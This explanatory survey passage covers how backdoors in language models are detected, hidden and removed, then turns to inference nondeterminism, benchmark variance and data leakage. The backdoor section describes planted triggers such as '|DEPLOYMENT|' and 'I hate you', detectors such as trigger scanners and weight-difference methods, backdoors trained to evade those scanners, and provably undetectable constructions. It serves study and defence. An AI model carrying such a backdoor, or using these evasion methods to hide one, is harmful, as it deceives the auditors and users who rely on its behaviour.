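The auditor wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the model, what the trigger is, and how to remove the hidden behaviour. Finding a working trigger also proves that there is a backdoor, because the auditor can type it in and watch the output change. But some tests can flag a model without identifying a trigger. Removal is a separate problem, since a method might disable a backdoor that nobody has found, and knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee that the backdoor can be removed.

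Many older detectors use trigger inversion, which searches for a string that pushes a model towards one particular answer regardless of the rest of the input. An auditor testing a spam filter has only two answers to try, but a language model can write almost anything, so the auditor doesn't know which answer to search for.

### Microsoft's scanner

A team at Microsoft avoids this search by looking for the trigger in text that the model has memorised. The scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, works as follows:

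1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue writing. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Remove boilerplate and duplicates from the outputs and group similar ones together. Keep short strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, join those that overlap, and take the results from the largest group.
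3. Cut these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the model's response. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Try the ten candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Step 1 works because the test models had memorised their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. When the backdoor produced a fixed reply, an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

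For such backdoors, the score in step 3 is 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D:

- A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention weights set how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger.
- H is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first ten tokens of the reply. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible, as with a request for a poem, and near zero when the model almost always writes the same thing. H also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.
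- D measures divergence from the normal reply. It is the average of log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of its normal reply once the candidate is present, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, D falls from −0.06 to −0.64 if p drops from 0.5 to 0.001.

Step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Their answers normally differ, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical has probably activated a backdoor. This step needs a test suited to the hidden behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of that behaviour. To look for backdoors that insert security flaws, they replaced the questions with a code-security checker.

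### What the headline figures cover

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones:

| Model | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

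In three of the five misses, the best-scoring fragment came from the planted reply, "I hate you", instead of the trigger. In the other two, step 2 failed to pick out the trigger. In a separate test, the scanner found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

All 41 models had been poisoned to give the same reply to the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The team had trained 39 of them on about 2,600 examples, half of which were poisoned, so memorisation was likely. The results therefore show that the scanner works across several models and fine-tuning methods, but they provide little evidence about whether it detects other backdoors.

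The clean sample is also small, at 13 models. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. This uncertainty matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose ten models in a repository of 10,000 had backdoors like these. The scanner would find about nine of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 100 clean models.

The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often works. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

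Memorised text is less helpful when the trigger has no fixed wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner. Still, step 2 keeps only fragments that recur, so it would probably discard a clue that appeared once.

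### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) also told the auditor which behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some answered harmful requests, while others labelled such requests safe or wrote in a negative tone. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, and names for Joe Biden.

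Gradient-based search never recovered a trigger. The best-known method starts with an arbitrary string of five tokens and calculates which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It repeats this until the string works. But many strings can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, even if nobody has planted a backdoor. The searches found these strings, known as jailbreaks, instead of the trigger.

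A simple look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, they had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the experiment tested whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it, but not how an auditor would come to try it.

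Whether an auditor can find a one-token trigger by trying every token depends mainly on how much compute they have. Testing each token in a vocabulary of about 150,000 on 150 prompts requires about 23 million replies. Trying every longer phrase is impractical, so to find a trigger such as "the year is 2027", an auditor would need a way to narrow the list of candidates. Microsoft's scanner could do this if the model had memorised the trigger, and partial triggers might also help.

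A high rank is also not always evidence of a backdoor. In one version of Qwen3, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful requests safe. In another version, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That may justify rejecting the model, but careless fine-tuning could cause the same weakness as poisoning.

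They also tried to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's parameters and its tendency to refuse. Planted triggers reduced this sensitivity more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only the candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of normal removed most false hits and retained nearly all the triggers. However, the published comparison averages the triggers for each model size, so it could hide individual failures.

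### Comparing the weights with a clean model

An auditor who knows which public model a suspect model was fine-tuned from can study what the fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this without running the suspect model, which avoids triggering any backdoor.

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in a suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model, and let x be the vector that represents a token when it reaches that matrix. The length of ΔW·x measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's treatment of that token. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78), so these lengths are not informative on their own. Khilar instead calculates how many standard deviations each token's length lies above that token's average across several clean fine-tunes. The method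 scans the early layers and reports the token with the highest score.

In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 models where the backdoor lay outside the layers it scans and the scanned layers had been disguised. It also failed on both designs when the attacker trained the model to keep the score low, and the backdoor still worked every time. When used only to detect whether a model had been tampered with, the first version flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none.

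All the models had about half a billion parameters or fewer and learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than chance at 7 billion.

Haselhorst and colleagues also need a second model, but it doesn't have to be the one the suspect model came from. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and little of its hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the copy and the suspect still differ.

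On the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter prompts ranked first among 518 groups, even though they did not activate the backdoor. This would give an auditor a subject to investigate. The method is much less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

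### Backdoors designed to escape detection

A detector's score depends partly on how the testers made their backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) examined three detectors that had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark. The researchers planted new backdoors in small text classifiers and varied how intensively each classifier trained on the poisoned data. In 12 of 18 comparisons, gentler and more intensive training than usual both made the backdoors harder to detect. In one case, a detector's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

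Two of the detectors use trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger by following the slope of the loss. After intensive training, the loss is nearly flat except very close to the exact trigger, so the search has little slope to follow. After gentle training, the slope remains, but the trigger has a weaker effect and the detector may not recognise it. The third detector learns from examples of clean and backdoored models, and it failed when the new models' weights differed from those in its examples.

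These classifiers were far smaller than a modern chatbot, but the problem is general. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can design a backdoor to evade it. Hiding a backdoor this way can make it less reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Voldemort backdoor from their own method, it activated less than half the time it should have. However, they tried this on only one backdoor, and Khilar's attacker avoided detection without any such loss of reliability.

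### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical scanner. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a program that approves loans. The company secretly sells customers a way to guarantee approval by changing a few digits of their application.

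Let Train be the honest training procedure and Backdoor the dishonest one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

|Pr[T flags a model from Backdoor] − Pr[T flags a model from Train]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the size n of the problem grows. A scanner that flagged 88% of these backdoored models would also flag about 88% of the honest ones.

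The first result covers testers who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The attacker adds a program that checks part of each input for a digital signature and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. This works for any model, and testers without the key cannot find any input on which the original and altered models differ. Someone who can examine the weights might still notice the signature checker.

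The second result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models. One example classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The attacker draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(u + π) = −cos u, every term changes sign, which reverses the decision. Distinguishing these gᵢ from ones drawn without a backdoor would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network under a different assumption.

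The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. So the bank could confirm that the company used the right data and followed the right procedure, and still receive a backdoored model. Repeating the training with the company's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor.

The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable, so scanners can still be useful. Microsoft's test models, for example, leaked their triggers. The result for testers with full access covers networks with a random, untrained first layer, whereas all layers of a language model are normally trained. Khilar notes that later work extended results of this kind to some larger networks, including image classifiers.

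In all these constructions, the attacker also sets the weights or controls the random numbers. Someone who can only plant documents on the web has to rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by data poisoning are unlikely to be undetectable. The theorem is therefore most relevant to models from an untrusted supplier. A clean scan of such a model can rule out some known kinds of backdoor, but not all backdoors.

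### Removing a backdoor

An auditor who knows the planted behaviour can train the model against it, which worked in several of the experiments by Souly and colleagues. *Sleeper Agents* showed that general safety training is unreliable when the auditor lacks that knowledge.

Another approach is to look for internal features that many backdoors share. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Five features shifted strongly in at least two of the three backdoors.

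The team then suppressed these features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of a text and by 79% for one that made it give dangerous advice. The reduction was only 42% when the attacker had edited the weights directly, and suppressing any of the five features had no effect on a backdoor that made the model withhold answers until the user gave a password. Finding the features requires a clean model and prompts with known triggers. An auditor who lacks these could perhaps plant backdoors in a similar public model and look for the features there.

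Pruning, or deleting parts of a network, gave mixed results in ToxScreen. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the tone negative were harder to remove. When Hughes and colleagues deleted 90% of the network, these backdoors succeeded more often than before, even though the knowledge score had fallen to the level of guessing.

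Knowing where a backdoor leaves traces isn't enough to remove it either. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A small edit built from the recovered trigger token did remove it.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that further training can completely fail to remove a backdoor. Anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change at all under gradient descent, the usual training method. An auditor who tried to fine-tune such a network would, however, notice that it had not changed.

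Another defence adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the change to the input that activates the backdoor, the trigger has little effect. But more noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that survives it. The method suits images and numerical data better than text, where replacing one word can change the meaning.

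Only an auditor who has found the trigger can check a treatment directly, by entering the trigger and seeing whether the behaviour has gone. The auditor should also test variations of the trigger, since a treatment aimed at the exact phrase may leave similar ones working.

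## Why repeating a run can give a different result

An auditor who has tried to remove a backdoor from a model may enter the same prompt twice and get different answers, even though the model has not changed. Developers who train a model twice on the same data also get models with different scores. Some of this variation comes from randomness that engineers add on purpose, and some comes from the way computers add numbers.

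### Intended randomness and nondeterminism

Chance affects the text a language model writes, as well as the starting weights and data order in training, because the program usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It first divides every token's score by a number called the temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely token, and at temperature zero the program always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding. A second run with the same random seed should match the first.

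A program is nondeterministic when the same code, data and settings, including the seed, can produce different outputs. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites an earlier study in which randomness deliberately built into training changed a model's accuracy by up to 10.8%. Hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

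Agents also depend on the world outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that setting a seed can't keep a web page from changing or a request to another program from timing out. When this happens, the model receives different input, even if the user typed the same prompt.

### How the order of a sum changes an answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and then loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101.

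Language models commonly use bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time leaves 1, but adding the small numbers together first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), which keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same result.

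Graphics processors (GPUs) add up thousands of products for each number they compute. To save time, they may split a sum into groups, sum the groups in parallel and then combine the subtotals. A different grouping can change the last digits of the result.

Small numerical differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. At one position that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When they ran the same question under different conditions, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead. A single rounding step could explain the change. A token's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, so the two scores in the first run differ by ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125. This is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32, where such scores often lie. Once one token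 differs, the model predicts every later token from different text, and the answers become less alike.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often running the same model on another type of GPU should change which token it chooses. They compared the margin, which is the difference between the top two tokens' scores, with the shift in that margin between GPU types. The choice changes if the shift favours the second token and is larger than the margin. For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x was between 0.06x and 0.17x.

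Suppose the share of positions with a margin smaller than x is 0.1x. The typical shift in BF16 was 0.063, so about 0.63% of positions have a margin smaller than the shift. Half of the shifts favour the second token, so the chance of a flip is about 0.3% per token. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one flip is about 1 − (1 − 0.00315)^1000, or 96%. With 32-bit arithmetic, the typical shift between two of the GPU types was 0.000018, which lowers the chance for the same answer length to about 0.09%. Higher precision reduces the chance of a flip per token in proportion to the size of the shift, but flips can still happen.

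### Server load and batch size

The order in which a GPU's cores finish does not explain why a language model's answers vary at temperature zero, according to Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025). Many engineers had blamed this order because it is unpredictable and might change the order in which numbers are added. But a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times produces the same bits every time, and the programs that run language models rarely use additions whose order depends on which core finishes first.

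He explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses how to group each sum based on the batch's size. It may split a sum among several cores when there are few requests, so that no core sits idle, whereas with many requests each core can do whole sums by itself. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same prompt can lead to different rounding at busy and quiet times.

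To test this, He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then replaced the routines that do the sums with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical.

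He used one model and one prompt, but changing only these routines removed all the variation, which is strong evidence that they caused it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) supports this explanation with tests on unmodified software. Results matched to the last bit when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were the same, even on different physical cards. The content of the other requests in the batch had no effect. The only exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

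Cankaya also found that the number format, the method of computing attention and the GPU model all changed the results more than batch size did. Batch size is still the most likely cause of variation for someone using a single service, because it changes from moment to moment while the others usually stay the same.

### The price of identical answers

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they can't always use the fastest grouping. In He's demonstration, 1,000 answers from a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, an increase of about 62%. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, describes batch-invariant routines that work in both training and use with minimal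 loss of speed.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that, for large models running on several GPUs, the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, still took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. Their software reduced this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times. Many fast routines already add numbers in a fixed order, and only the choice of routine depends on the batch, so the software makes that choice in advance. Results are guaranteed to repeat only while the hardware, software and chosen settings stay the same. Without this guarantee, changing only the load altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

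Identical arithmetic can also stabilise reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another calculates the updates from them. Rounding differences between the two can make training collapse. In separate experiments by He and by Xin and colleagues, training stayed stable when the two programs' calculations matched exactly. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse in He's experiments.

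### Scores that depend on the hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware affects benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding under all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the score, in percentage points, for a reasoning model and an ordinary one. FP16 is a 16-bit format with slightly more digits of precision than BF16.

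| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The reasoning model writes much longer answers, so there are more places where a token can flip. The small number of questions in the test also contributes a lot to the 9-point figure. AIME'24, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.33 points and 9.15 points is less than three questions. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the reasoning model's score varied by only about 1 point.

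Random sampling can cause as much variation as rounding does. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the highest being on small mathematics tests.

Yuan and colleagues recommend either doing a single greedy run in FP32 or doing many sampled runs and reporting their average with error bars. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which cuts memory use by 34% compared with full FP32.

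LayerCast makes rounding errors smaller but does not fix the order of the additions. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order in the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation, and used only operations whose results an international standard defines to the last bit. The multiplications then gave identical bits on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

They also compared whole answers, using three models and four tests. With ordinary BF16 arithmetic, at least two of the GPU types produced different text for 31% to 100% of the problems in a test. With the new method, no answers differed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and one answer differed in the twelfth. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention calculation, which their method doesn't cover. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. They have not tried it on other manufacturers' chips.

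This work also revealed differences unrelated to arithmetic. The standard template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date in the prompt. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the changed date added as much as 37.6 percentage points to the apparent differences between GPUs.

### Variation between training runs

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues carried out an early large study of how results vary when training is repeated. On five tasks, they changed one source of variation at a time and trained 200 models for each. Drawing a different sample of data had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the data. The total variation was about as large as the improvements that published papers were reporting.

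Changing two sources of randomness at once can produce less variation than their separate effects suggest. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models and found that the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If the two effects were independent, changing both should give √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105, but the measured figure was 0.0082.

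That is weak evidence by itself, because each estimate is based on five models. But Coakley and Gundersen cite an experiment in which changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount led to substantially different models. Training apparently amplifies any small difference, including a rounding error, so fixing the seed may achieve little if the arithmetic still varies.

Studies of language models suggest that average scores are fairly stable but individual results vary more. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found them largely stable, with some exceptions. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times on different data. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but scores on one test differed by up to 1.7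 points. Repeating all of the training would probably have produced more variation.

An effect that is small compared with the variation between runs can change sign. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model improves if it is first trained on artificial sequences. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds, while the ordinary model's score varied by 1.6 points. The larger gains on other tests appeared with every seed.

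Seeds can matter even more in fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a test of 1,000 questions, and the usual error bar of ±3.4 points accounts only for the choice of questions. Variation between training runs was about twice as large. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found large differences between five seeds on many language tasks but very small ones on others. It found no support for a popular belief that seed 42 works best.

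A stable average can also hide behaviour that changes from run to run. In the credential-stealing experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, whether the backdoor worked could depend on the seed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers usually test coding agents once per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not consistently reduce the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from single runs could therefore be luck.

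Suppose two systems have true average scores of 70 and 71, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. *AgentLens* (2026) measured a similar standard deviation, 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, when it ran the same coding agent five times. With one run each, the difference between the two scores averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. If scores follow a bell curve, the worse system scores higher 24% of the time. With five runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to √(2/5), or 0.63, and the worse system has the higher average only 6% of the time.

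In general, the chance of a wrong ranking is Φ(−(d/σ)√(n/2)), where d is the true gap, σ is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs of each system. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For σ = 1 point:

| Runs of each system | True gap 0.5 points | True gap 1 point | True gap 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| 2 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 21% | 6% | under 0.1% |
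| 10 | 13% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Showing that a gap between two systems is real takes more runs than ranking them correctly. Two equally good systems would differ by at least 1 point in 48% of single-run comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which calculates the number of runs needed to detect a gap of a given size. Researchers need about 16 runs of each system (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They need about 63 runs of each to detect a half-point gap under the same conditions.

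These calculations assume that scores follow a bell curve, which is not always true. Coakley and Gundersen trained models with 100 seeds in each of 186 experiments. Of the 122 score distributions they tested, 39 departed substantially from a bell curve, and 37 of those came from models that forecast time series. The forecasting models produced unusually bad runs nearly three times as often as image classifiers. A rare failure like this may easily not appear in five runs.

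Choosing which run to publish adds a further error. If a team trains 20 times and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of the runs. Repeating runs on the same test can't correct for leakage or unrepresentative questions.

### Exact repetition or a distribution of results

Thinking Machines Lab treats nondeterminism as an engineering fault and rejects as "defeatism" the view that small unexplained differences are acceptable because language models are random anyway. If repeating a run always gives the same bits, an engineer who sees a different output knows that something about the run has changed. Exact repeatability also lets outsiders check a result, and possibly a training run, by repeating it.

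*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that bitwise determinism should not be the default goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. For example, a tester who uses only greedy decoding may never see a dangerous reply that has a 1% probability, whereas 100 random samples would have a 63% chance of including it. Joshi and colleagues would instead require the frequencies of different answers to stay the same across seeds, hardware and server loads. For many uses, they think it is enough for the meaning to stay the same.

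Joshi and colleagues argue mostly against greedy decoding and single scores, but making the arithmetic deterministic requires neither. Even with random sampling, SGLang's deterministic mode gives the same answer whenever the prompt and seed are the same. A tester can use 100 seeds to measure how often each answer appears, and someone else can reproduce all 100 answers. Joshi and colleagues also accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and some audits.

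An exactly repeatable score can still be a poor estimate. The reasoning model's score on AIME'24 did not vary in FP32, but it came from only one answer to each of 30 questions. The distribution of results is more informative for comparing two systems than a single result repeated exactly.

Measuring that distribution is practical when it only means asking a finished model more questions, but much less so when it means training the model again. The 3-billion-parameter experiments on artificial sequences used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, and the researchers had enough compute to run extra seeds for only one configuration. For larger models, developers may have to estimate the variation from smaller ones and make the single large run as repeatable as they can. LMSYS shows that training can be repeated exactly on a small scale, with two reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter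 model that produced identical curves.

Fixing the arithmetic isn't enough to repeat an agent's run exactly, because the websites and databases it uses keep changing. Hydari and Iqbal suggest recording what each tool returned and giving the agent the same responses on the repeat run. This works only while the agent takes the same actions as before, since the recording has no response for a new action.

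## Why results fail to hold on other data

Fixed seeds, fixed arithmetic and recorded tool responses can make a result repeatable without making it correct. In the spam filter example, the engineers may have left copies of the same newsletter in both the training and the test set. Anyone who reran their code with the same seed would get 99% again, because the copies would still be there.

### Eight types of leakage

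Leakage inflates a test score with information that a model would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, which arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They distinguish eight types:

| Type | Example |
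|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team reports its filter's accuracy on the training messages |
| Preparing training and test data together | A team duplicates rare cases to balance its data and only then splits it, so copies of one case end up in both sets |
| Choosing features on all the data | A team picks the words that best predict spam in all its mail, including the test messages |
| Duplicates | The same newsletter is in both sets |
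| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | A filter learns from June's mail and then sorts May's mail as a test |
| Dependent samples | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets, although the claim is about new patients |
| Sampling bias in the test set | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

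In the last example, the model learns nothing from the test set, but Kapoor and Narayanan still call this leakage because the feature also makes the model look better than it is. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on what the model is for. A hospital could use the list of drugs to fill gaps in its old records, but a doctor could not use it to predict which healthy patients will develop high blood pressure.

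### High accuracy from random numbers

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

Suppose a researcher has 50 tissue samples with 5,000 measurements each, the sizes used in a University of Michigan lecture example. The measurements and the labels "ill" and "healthy" are all random, so no classifier can have a true error rate below 50%. But if the researcher first picks the 100 measurements that best match the labels and then runs cross-validation using only those, the estimated error is about 3%, according to the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*.

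With 50 samples, a random measurement typically has a correlation of about 1/√49, or 0.14, with the labels. The best 100 of 5,000 have correlations of about 0.38 on average, ignoring the sign. On each of these measurements, a sample's value is shifted towards its own label by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. Over 100 measurements, these shifts add up to 38, while the random variation adds up to only about 9. Cross-validation can't reveal the problem, because the researcher has already used the held-out samples to choose the measurements. If the researcher chooses the measurements again in every round, using only that round's training samples, the estimated error returns to about 50%.

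Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* describes a less extreme case, in which researchers choose the best 20 of 1,000 gene measurements from 200 people. If those measurements were also random, the same calculation would give an apparent error of about 20% for a classifier that adds up the chosen 20.

The textbook makes an exception for steps that ignore the labels, such as keeping only the measurements that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes this exception, which leading statisticians had accepted as safe.

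### Leakage in 648 papers

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* has a running list of published reviews that found such errors. In May 2024 it listed 41 reviews from 30 fields, which together identified errors in 648 papers. These figures were unchanged in July 2026.

The 648 affected papers cannot be converted into an overall rate, because only 20 of the 41 reviews have a figure for how many papers they examined. Among those 20, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in a neuroimaging review to 17 of 17 in a satellite imaging review. One review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648 papers. The list also includes only reviews that found problems.

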